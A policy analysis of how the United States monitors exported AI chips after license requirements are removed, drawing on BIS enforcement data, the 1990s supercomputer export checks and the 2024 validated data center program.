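# Monitoring exported AI compute after license requirements are removed

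## Export licenses for AI chips and what remains when they are removed

American companies design most of the processors that train and run large AI models, and the United States treats the most powerful of these as dual-use goods, or civilian products with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls where they may go. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS calls AI chips above certain performance levels, and the servers that contain them, "advanced computing items". For some destinations, a seller needs an export license, which is government permission for a particular export, usually with conditions on the buyer and the use. Sellers can export the chips to other destinations without a license. Since July 2026, these have included the government of the United Arab Emirates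 (UAE) and approved companies there.

The risks that led to a license requirement remain after it is removed. A buyer can still resell the chips to a firm in China, let a forbidden customer use them over a network, or run weapons calculations on them. These are all forms of diversion, which is the movement of chips, or of access to them, to a forbidden place, user or use. Someone still has to detect diversion with the information and legal authority that remain, and how much remains depends on what the license did.

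### What a license adds to a sale

The exporter applies for a license before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) screens the parties against its watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also take part in the review, according to *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS can also send an official to visit the buyer before it decides, but these pre-license checks are rare, and most applications are reviewed only on paper. According to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, it processed about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods in calendar 2025, in 62 days on average, and completed 54 pre-license checks in the fiscal year.

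Export licenses can also carry conditions. A recent example is the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the conditions for a seller of Nvidia's H200 chip. The seller must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders, and that total shipments to China stay within half of the equivalent American shipments. It must also document the downstream users, restrict resale, and tell BIS about prospective remote users (customers who use the chips only over a network). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, adds that the conditions restrict service to remote users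 in eight places, including China and Russia, and to users whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them.

The condition on remote users restricts rentals of computing time, which the rest of export law handles awkwardly because renting moves no goods. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, by 369 votes to 22, to remove doubt about BIS's power over such rentals. A condition on the hardware avoids the problem, because the operator (the company or institution that runs the data center) accepts limits on its customers in exchange for the chips. That agreement ends when the license is removed.

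Exporters that violate license conditions can lose the license and be fined. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that this maximum is too low to deter anyone, and compared it with about $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. The comparison works for small shipments, but the maximum for a $100 million order of servers is $200 million, so for AI clusters the harder problem is detecting the violation.

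A license alone also verifies very little. Tang and Tran point out that buyers in China can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide who benefits, and that American officials have little leverage in China to audit the promises. BIS has written commitments, some information about users, and grounds for punishment if the commitments turn out to be false.

### How the requirement can end

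The EAR sort countries into groups, and a country's group determines which license exceptions its buyers can use. BIS can therefore loosen controls on a whole country by moving it to a less restricted group, as it did for the UAE in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But BIS kept the license requirement for advanced computing items except where the final recipient and every end user are approved entities, which the regulations name as allowed to receive the chips without a license. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that much of the press coverage missed this.

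When BIS approves a buyer by name, it reviews the company's compliance record and capabilities once instead of reviewing each sale. BIS can still revoke the approval. In September 2025, it revoked the "validated end-user" status that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive manufacturing equipment without individual licenses. The factories now need those licenses. An approval can also have an expiry date, which forces a new review without anyone having to prove misconduct.

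BIS can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework for chip exports, and would not enforce it in the meantime. In July 2026 the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, but BIS was enforcing it only for certain country groups and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters had trouble telling which requirements still applied. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, BIS took a year to clarify that the pause had never affected a November 2023 requirement, under which a Chinese-owned company needs a license even when it takes delivery in Singapore or Malaysia. Non-enforcement is the easiest of these changes to reverse, since BIS need only start enforcing the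 rule again, but until then the rule produces no license applications or license conditions.

### Duties and levers that remain

Part 744 of the EAR requires a license for listed users and for certain uses, including weapons programs, regardless of the ordinary rule for the destination. BIS specified in the UAE rule that an entity's approval does not override Part 744. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises clients that exporters must still screen for restricted parties, forbidden uses and sanctions. Exporters must also keep records for five years. Shipments under the main exception that the UAE rule opened must still be filed in the Automated Export System, the government's electronic register of exports, as licensed shipments are.

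These duties produce less information than a license. A filing records where a shipment was going at the time of export. The Part 744 rules on use mostly depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, and license conditions were one reason exporters looked into how their products would be used. A seller can write substitutes for those conditions into its contract. Morrison Foerster recommends audit rights, grounds for suspending service, and a duty to cooperate with government checks, but the seller decides whether to enforce these terms against its own customer.

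The government's strongest remaining leverage is its control over future chip supply. An operator that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to stay in good standing, because BIS can remove it from the approved list or put it on the Entity List. That list names foreign parties that cannot receive controlled American goods without a license, which BIS seldom grants. The threat works poorly against a company that already has the chips it needs.

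The Entity List also works only if BIS uses it. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department on July 29, 2026 that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 additions in 2023. Warren opposes the administration, but anyone can check her count against published notices. BIS responds to such criticism by pointing to its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Unlike a listing, which would stop the next sale, those penalties punish sales that have already happened.

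### Where the chips are, who uses them, and for what

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a think tank report, Avellar (2026) distinguishes three kinds of verification that people often conflate. End-location verification establishes that the chips are where they are supposed to be. End-user verification establishes who owns, controls or can use them, and whether those parties are legitimate. End-use verification establishes what the chips are computing.

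Suppose a data center in a permitted country holds 8,000 advanced chips, and an inspector matches every serial number to a rack. The operator is a local company with no hidden shareholders. Its one large customer is a drug-discovery firm with a real laboratory, real staff and no link to any restricted party. The cluster passes on location and users but fails on use, because the firm spends a tenth of its computing time designing nerve agents. Inspecting the racks and the company registry would not reveal this.

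For the near term, Avellar proposes checking use by comparing the customer's declared use with public records of its business. This would not catch this firm either, because it declares drug discovery, which is its business. The method is better suited to crude cases, such as a property company that orders a thousand AI servers.

### Who checks today

The people who check on exported items are mainly BIS's export control officers, enforcement officials who work from American embassies and consulates. They conduct end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries about an exported item. A check made after delivery is called a post-shipment verification.

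The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes the inspection procedure. Specialists search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky transactions. They notify the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges a visit, inspects the goods and collects evidence. A supervisor then assigns a rating. A "favorable" rating closes the matter. An "unfavorable" rating means there were signs of a violation and should lead to an investigation. An "unverified" rating means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or was not at its address. An unfavorable or unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list.

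These checks can also cover exports that need no license, because BIS's targeting strategy includes unlicensed transactions. Those exports got less attention, at least in 2020, when an audit found that BIS was not regularly screening them for forbidden parties. For a licensed sale, BIS can give the officer a copy of the license, with all its conditions, to compare with what the officer finds, but for an unlicensed sale the officer has only the general prohibitions to check against.

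An end-use visit can reveal that the stated destination of exported chips is false. ALX Solutions, a California company whose operators federal prosecutors charged in August 2025 with smuggling AI chips to China, had failed an end-use check in Singapore. An officer can see what a machine tool makes by watching it, but can't tell what chips are used for by looking at them, because a rack looks the same whatever it computes.

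BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of controlled goods in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025), so each handled roughly 135 checks in the year, or about one every two working days. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, put the number of enforcement officials abroad at 25 and asked Congress for money to raise it to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

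That expansion is part of a request for $450 million and 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* gives the breakdown. Congress had enacted $235 million for 2026, 23 percent more than the year before, according to Torres (2026) in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
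|---|---|---|---|
| BIS as a whole | about $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement arm | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The Senate committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, close to the full request, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill is one of the spending bills that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on November 12.

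More money will not fix every enforcement problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reviewed the 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. It found that 99 were still open, including 23 that had never taken place. Managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because the case-tracking software cannot send reminders. The May audit describes specialists sifting through millions of shipping records by hand.

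Both audits stress that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. For China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, it made 174 checks against about 1.8 million exports, or about one check for every ten thousand exports. BIS fairly objects that most exports are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. The useful figure would be the share of high-risk shipments that it checks. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many such checks would be enough, but BIS declined, saying that a target would push officers to rush. Its annual total does not separate AI chips from other goods, so it does not show how many exported clusters American officials have visited.

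### What the operator wants to keep secret

Every check reduces the operator's privacy, and checking what the chips compute reduces it far more than counting them. A count of serial numbers reveals the size of the cluster and perhaps how the operator connects, powers and cools the machines, which affects how much work it gets from each chip. A check on users requires customer names, which competitors would like to have.

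A check on use goes further and may expose utilization, the share of time the chips are busy, from which a rival or a lender could judge how well the business is doing. It may also come close to exposing the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with a copy can run) and the training methods (the data, code and settings that produced them). Tang and Tran report that the experts they convened were warier of monitoring workloads, the computing jobs on a cluster, than of checking location. Working out what a job is can mean matching activity, payments and identities across many accounts, most of which belong to lawful users such as researchers and start-ups. The weights and methods usually belong to those customers too, so the operator may have no right to show them to an inspector even if willing.

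## American supercomputers abroad in the 1990s: license-free sales and later checks

From January 1996, American companies no longer needed a license to sell many supercomputers to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. Within about a year, some American machines were in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress responded in 1997 by ordering officials to visit every computer above a certain speed subsequently exported to such countries, whether or not the sale had needed a license. Officers could easily find the machines but could not see what they were calculating, and the same is true of AI clusters today.

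### Safeguards on licensed machines

In the mid-1980s, India asked to buy American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. Officials in Washington worried that India would use them to design weapons or leak the technology to the Soviet Union. They wanted Americans to operate the machines and make surprise inspections, but India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986, Washington had reportedly dropped those demands (The Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). In October 1987, the two governments agreed on the $20 million sale of a Cray X-MP/14, which had one processor instead of the two India had wanted (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). It went into service at India's weather forecasting center in March 1989.

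The export license still came with conditions. Charles Clark managed the British-based engineers who supported the machine for its maker, Cray Research. In *Cray Customer Service*, he recalls that such licenses often restricted who could use a system, and that India's required physical security. The weather center hired a platoon of soldiers to provide it. India also seems to have accepted more American supervision than the 1986 reports suggested. *Fray over Cray*, by Martin and Raghuram, describes the machine as under "direct" American security until 1994.

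The restrictions on users had some effect. In May 1992, the Times of India reported that the weather center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that Cray cited the incident as proof that its safeguards worked. But the engineers had asked openly, so the incident reveals little about whether the center would have noticed a missile calculation that someone passed off as weather research.

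Cray lost a second Indian sale after American agencies argued for two years over safeguards for a $10 million machine it had already built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then it had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small computers. India later sold Params to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and to two institutes in Russia.

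The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published a standard "Security Safeguard Plan" for buyers of licensed machines to sign. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the version that followed a 2006 rule change, requires the buyer to admit only approved users, keep usage logs for at least two years, and block remote access unless BIS authorizes it. American officials may inspect at short notice and analyze any program that has run on the machine. The plan contains no promise to keep those programs or logs confidential. BIS expected to ask most commercial buyers only for a signed certification, which would have spared them the most intrusive terms.

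Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned weather models in China, told The Next Platform that an export license required an American citizen to check the logs of a supercomputer that IBM had sold to the Chinese weather service. The logs recorded each job's running time and program name. Every three months, Christidis sorted the jobs by user and application and sent a report to IBM's Washington office for the government. He never found anything suspicious. He pointed out that nobody simulating a nuclear explosion would name the file after it, so he had to judge from the pattern of the jobs. He was well placed to do this because he knew how weather forecasting jobs normally run, but he also worked for a company that wanted to keep its customer.

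Logs are harder to interpret when a machine has many legitimate uses. In 1994 the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to a network of Israeli universities, some of which had links to nuclear weapons and missile work. Cray's staff would have access at all times, but they would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it. The license allowed aircraft design. An American official who opposed the sale argued that no expert could distinguish airflow calculations for aircraft from those for missiles well enough to support a diplomatic protest (Wisconsin Project, *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*). A cloud provider's AI cluster is more like the Israeli network than the Chinese weather computer, because its customers use it for many purposes.

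By 1998 the U.S. government had mostly stopped monitoring exported supercomputers. Commerce Department officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did (*Export Controls*, 1998). They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, although license conditions could provide for both. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring.

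### The decision to drop licenses

Regulators measured a computer's maximum speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Under the first President Bush, any computer above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. It then made a larger change, effective January 1996, that sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed.

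Western Europe, Japan and other close allies formed tier 1 and needed no licenses. The seven countries in tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. Civilian buyers there could now receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. Military buyers, and those involved in spreading nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, needed a license for any machine above 2,000 MTOPS.

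The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be so widespread by 1997 that nobody could control them. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion and lacked the assessment its sponsors had requested of what countries of concern could do with the machines. The Commerce Department replied that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military applications, but when GAO asked for supporting research, Commerce produced none beyond the Stanford study.

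Approved licenses fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, exports of high performance computers rose from about 300 machines a year to about 3,300, partly because computers were getting faster and more of them qualified as high performance.

When the government dropped license requirements, it also dropped the safeguard plans that came with them. One pending application was for a Cray supercomputer bound for an Israeli military site that American staff could not enter. An interagency committee had voted against the sale, partly because the machine would go into what a Cray official called "a black hole". After the change, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, and the government approved the sale (Wisconsin Project, *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*).

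Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. They also had to report their license-free sales to Commerce every quarter, naming the user and the purpose. GAO found these reports inconsistent and incomplete. One company named only one reseller, although its officials said it used several. The company could not identify the users those resellers sold to. Another company gave the end use of several machines as "resale".

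### The sales to weapons laboratories

The arrangement failed quickly. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project and a campaigner for tighter controls, told the House Committee on National Security that IBM and Silicon Graphics had supplied computers to Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories (*Testimony*, 1997). He said Silicon Graphics had shipped four machines. GAO counted 17 computers sent illegally to one Russian weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

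Before Silicon Graphics made its sale, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had both applied for licenses to sell to the same customer, and the New York Times had reported Hewlett-Packard's application. Milhollin found it incredible that Silicon Graphics had not noticed, and thought the sale looked deliberate. Even if it was an oversight, the company had missed a warning that existed only because two competitors had applied for licenses. If every seller had treated the buyer as a civilian, officials would have had no application to examine.

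The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, told Congress in late 1997 about four investigations into computer exports, two involving Russia and two involving China. China had cooperated, and a Sun Microsystems machine came back to the United States on November 9. Russian officials were only considering moving their machines to sites that did unclassified research. In both countries, the United States knew where the computers were but depended on the host government to get them back.

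### Advance notice and a mandatory visit

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. President Clinton signed it on November 18, 1997, after twice threatening to veto it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). The act kept the license-free category but required new steps from exporters before a sale and from the government after it.

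An exporter now had to notify Commerce before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license; otherwise it could ship.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters sent 938 notices in the first 13 months and that the agencies objected to 101. Commerce approved 16 of the resulting license applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales. Some exporters responded by substituting computers just slow enough to need no license.

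Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received American supercomputers without a license. Commerce said these were only 2.61 percent of the earlier license-free exports. GAO agreed that the share was small but thought the cases showed that the notices were exposing suspect buyers. The notices also let officials use intelligence that exporters did not have. Twenty-nine of the objections, for instance, concerned Chinese telecommunications buyers, which the arms control agency believed had close ties to the military.

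After the sale, Commerce had to visit every computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3, licensed or not. The act set no deadline for the visits. Commerce reported the following figures for exports between November 18, 1997 and November 17, 1998:

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
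| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 |
| Twelve other countries | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Overall, officials had visited 27 percent of the machines, far above the share of exports that BIS checks today. Outside China, they had visited just over half and had planned or requested most of the remaining visits. The staff could manage the number of machines, and China was the main reason for the shortfall.

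### Why officials could not visit machines in China

American officials need a foreign government's consent to inspect goods in its territory, even if Congress requires the inspection. Until June 1998, China refused inspections because it saw them as an infringement of its sovereignty. That month, the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry reached a nonbinding arrangement, and China began to allow inspections on certain conditions. It still refused them for computers shipped earlier, so 105 machines could not be inspected.

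Officials could not visit another 82 machines because of a gap in the American rules. A visit required an end-user certificate from the Chinese government, but Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one for license-free sales until its January 1999 regulation, which covered shipments after February 11. For about eight months after China agreed to visits in principle, American companies kept shipping machines that officials could not visit. Commerce could have prevented this by requiring the certificate for every license-free sale as soon as the arrangement was in place.

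The friendly governments of Britain, France and Germany also refused to let American officials make these visits. They carried out the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington. This arrangement protects sovereignty and may also protect the operator's secrets from foreign officials, but it leaves the United States relying on another government's competence and honesty.

A GAO official told the Senate that Commerce had still not visited any of the computers that went to China before the arrangement and thought it futile to try (Johnson 2000). The law still required those visits.

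### What an officer could learn on a visit

Commerce usually sent two-agent teams on trips of two or three weeks, during which they also carried out pre-license checks and taught local businesses about export law. Staff at American embassies made other visits. Under Commerce's guidelines, they were to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, and ask who had remote access and why. They also had to consider whether the security seemed excessive for a commercial site and whether a military organization appeared to own or run it.

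Most of these questions are about the user, which is sensible when the user's identity is enough to judge whether the computer is being misused. An officer who finds a computer inside a nuclear weapons laboratory does not need to know which program it is running. But if the computer is at a Chinese telephone company, as the notice said it would be, the officer still knows very little about whether the company also runs military communications on it.

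GAO's auditors concluded in 1998 that visiting officials confirmed where a computer was but did not verify how it was used. Specialists at the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that a user could easily hide what a machine was doing, and that the officials had no computer-specific training. An expert could find out more by examining the data inside the computer, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Buyers of license-free machines had also signed no safeguard plan, so they had not promised to keep logs or show them to anyone.

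Many operators would have resisted that kind of examination. Clark recalls that when Cray began to offer technical support over a modem in the early 1980s, many customers would not allow outside access to their systems, even for repairs by their own supplier. Some were secret government sites, and others were companies protecting their intellectual property.

Commerce reported to Congress that all 104 visits had produced favorable results, meaning that an official had seen the machine and found nothing inconsistent with the license or the license exception. That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because Commerce left out a separate check it had not completed, in which officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military user. The visits could therefore detect, and perhaps deter, diversion to other users, but they offered no comparable evidence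 about misuse by the intended user.

The advance notice seems to have been the more effective of the two duties. It stopped dozens of sales before delivery and needed no foreign consent. But it was also the closest to a license, because officials again reviewed every buyer before shipment.

### Faster hardware and higher thresholds

The administration had opposed the act partly because it tied the government to a fixed speed threshold. In its 1997 testimony, BXA argued that processor capability doubled every eighteen months and that a single chip of 2,000 MTOPS would be on sale the next year. The threshold might soon cover video game consoles. Users could also link small computers into a more powerful system, as India had done with the Param. By GAO's figures, five ordinary desktop computers of 1998 had a combined rating of about 2,000 MTOPS.

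Commerce also argued that as prices fell and speeds rose, more computers would exceed the speed threshold, until its officers could not visit them all. It complained that the visits were already taking staff away from investigations. GAO asked for examples of other checks that had suffered and for an estimate of when the task would become impossible, but Commerce provided neither. Commerce was still right that the number of computers to visit would grow. A duty to visit every computer above a fixed speed must eventually cover ordinary office equipment, so the threshold has to keep rising.

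In the debate over how far to raise the licensing threshold, BXA maintained that the government could not control computers that were available everywhere. But GAO's 1998 study found that tier 3 countries could not readily obtain machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American subsidiaries dominated the market abroad, and the main foreign producers had export controls of their own. American officials estimated that India's Param reached only about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test it.

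In July 1999 the administration raised the license threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. It also announced that the thresholds for military buyers and for advance notices would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 after a six-month wait required by law. The threshold for visits stayed at 2,000, so Commerce would have to visit some machines that exporters could ship without notifying it first. GAO's *Export Controls* report of November 1999 found that the administration's justification to Congress for the changes did not fully meet the law's requirements.

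The George W. Bush administration justified another increase in December 2001, again mainly by arguing that the computers were widely available. GAO's later *Export Controls* report objected that countries of concern would gain unrestricted access to computers they had struggled to build themselves, and that the United States could not monitor the use of many of the computers it exported. Some members of Congress wanted to go further and repeal the notice and visit requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003) covered bills that would have done so.

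Of these checks, the exporter's reporting requirement has lasted longest. In July 2026, the EAR still had a section on "post shipment verification reporting" for high performance computers (eCFR, *High performance computers*). A seller that exports a computer above a performance threshold to a tier 3 country must report the user's name and address and the machine's serial numbers by the end of the following month. The section does not require any official to visit the machine.

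## The 2024 validated data center program: approval in exchange for inspections

In October 2024, BIS offered to let data center operators abroad receive AI chips without a license for each shipment if they disclosed their customers and security arrangements, reported to BIS twice a year and let American officials inspect their data centers. Buyers of license-free supercomputers in the 1990s had made no such promises, which is one reason the officers who visited them learned so little. As of May 2026, the approved list still named no data center, so only the program's design can be assessed.

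The Data Center Validated End User program extended the older "validated end-user" program, which covered companies in China and India, mostly chipmakers and their suppliers. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers in any country to which exports of advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The new program covered the chips and nearly all the other controlled equipment that a data center needs.

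### What the applicant disclosed

Either the operator or its supplier could apply. The application had to describe the operator's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its ties to any government or military organization, and its dealings with anyone on the Entity List or several other American blacklists. The operator also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it.

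BIS then asked the applicant to explain how it protected the site, including its physical defenses, the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in, the network layout and the names of its service providers. BIS also asked for plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting and incident response, and a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain.

One required document, the "technology control plan", had to state how much computing power each intended use would need. BIS could have compared later reports with that plan. If an operator had planned to use a tenth of its capacity for drug discovery and later reported using half, officials could have asked it to explain the increase.

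### Who reviewed the application

The End-User Review Committee decided on applications. Commerce chairs it, and the other permanent members are State, Defense and Energy, the same departments that review ordinary licenses. According to BIS, the committee considers the level of technology, the end customers and the applicant's compliance plans, among other things. It could also request a site visit before approval.

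The operator's national government was also supposed to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the operator would use the technology safely and securely. Unlike China in the 1990s, the host government had to cooperate before the first shipment. But the rule did not specifically require that government to promise to admit American inspectors, so a dispute over sovereignty was still possible.

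If the committee approved, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and conditions tailored to the risk. BIS said the operator might, for example, have to bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or keep the computing power it supplied to countries of concern below a threshold.

Conditions like these would have been stricter than the law at the time. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a foreign data center could generally give remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips. Under such conditions, a validated operator might have had to turn away business that its competitors could lawfully accept.

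### Reports and on-site reviews

Approved operators would report to BIS every July and January on the previous six months. The reports would include, "as appropriate", an inventory of the items received, the delivery dates and who took delivery, a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of current customers and what each one used.

Foreign companies that passed American chips on to a validated operator had to file their own reports of the quantity and value of what they sent. BIS could compare these with the operator's inventory. If a reseller reported 5,000 chips and the operator listed 4,600, someone would have to account for the other 400. BIS would not detect missing chips this way if the two companies colluded, or if chips left the building after the operator counted them, so officials would still need to visit and count the chips themselves.

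The reports were less useful for catching a forbidden customer. A company that rented the cluster in February, trained a model and left in May might not count as a "current" customer in July. The operator did have to report material changes promptly, and a new customer might have counted as one, since the customer list was part of the application. BIS should have asked operators to list every customer served during the period.

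The reports on use depended on the operator's knowledge and honesty. A cloud provider usually knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may know little about what the customer computes. For example, a report would have listed a drug-discovery firm that designs nerve agents without mentioning the nerve agents.

Operators also agreed to let officials review their records, on site if BIS asked. These reviews covered the operator's certifications and the information in its reports, and the approval letter could provide for inspections to check the other conditions. Unlike the safeguard plans for licensed supercomputers, the rule did not give officials a general right to examine customers' programs. This would have protected customers' secrets better, but it would have left inspectors with less evidence to check a workload description they suspected was false.

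BIS could probably have managed the visits. It expected the rule to produce ten applications. Approving all ten operators and visiting each twice a year would have meant 20 visits a year, or about 1 percent of the end-use checks it made in fiscal 2025. Operators with several sites would have needed more visits, but the workload would still have grown with the number of data centers rather than the number of machines.

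### The security duties added in January 2025

Fifteen weeks after creating the program, BIS split it into two kinds of approval in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. A "universal" validated operator could build in most of the world with one approval. It or its parent company had to be headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. A "national" validated operator could come from many more countries but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build.

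BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set out guidelines for both kinds of operator. An operator needed a track record of, or a credible plan for, meeting established physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centers, complying with American export law, and respecting human rights. Under the October 2024 version, BIS would have set security conditions for each operator individually. The supplement set a common written standard, and BIS promised not to impose other requirements on universal operators as a condition of approval.

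The owner of the chips had to certify that it would follow the guidelines. If it could not certify every guideline because other companies helped run the site, those companies also had to provide written commitments. A separate company that operated the chips needed its own approval. These requirements were an improvement because often one company owns the chips and another runs the data center, and the owner's promise would not bind the people with access to the machines.

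Operators had a year to meet some of the guidelines. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 15, 2026 as the effective date of the baseline security obligations.

While BIS strengthened the security duties, it cut back the reports:

| | October 2024 version | Universal (January 2025) | National (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
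| Inventory and delivery dates | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer list in the application and reports | yes | no | yes |
| Report on how the operator uses its computing power | yes | no | no |
| On-site review of records | yes | yes | yes |
| Limit on computing power | possible condition | limits on geographic spread | cap for each company in each country |

BIS measured the national caps in total processing performance, the EAR's rating of a chip's computing power. The caps rose from 633 million in early 2025 to about 5.06 billion in 2027. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the caps would have allowed a company the equivalent of roughly 40,000 H100s per country at first and 320,000 by 2027.

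A cap limits the damage from an operator that breaks its promises, and an inspector can check compliance by counting chips. But the shorter reports would have given BIS much less information about who used the chips and for what. BIS seems to have relied on a universal operator's nationality instead of information about its customers. If a Chinese company had rented chips in an American cloud provider's Malaysian data center, the provider would not have had to name that company in its six-monthly report.

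### Approvals, objections and present status

BIS publishes the names of validated end users in the EAR. On May 17, 2026, the list contained five companies, four in China and one in India, all under the older program. A very recent approval might not have appeared, because an operator could use its approval letter before its name was published. But the data center program was by then more than 19 months old, and BIS had almost certainly approved nobody for most of that time. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) had already announced separate codes in the electronic export register for sales to universal and national validated operators, so the government had prepared to process shipments.

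Timing probably explains the empty list better than the burden of disclosure does. Operators had fifteen weeks to apply under the original terms, and each needed its government to open talks with Washington. Four months after the rewrite, BIS announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Anyone who applied after that sought approval under terms BIS had said it would replace.

The best-documented objections concern the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry association, objected to a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas and said the controls covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were. US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These complaints were about who needed permission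 and how many chips they could buy, so they are little evidence of whether operators would have accepted inspections in return for faster deliveries.

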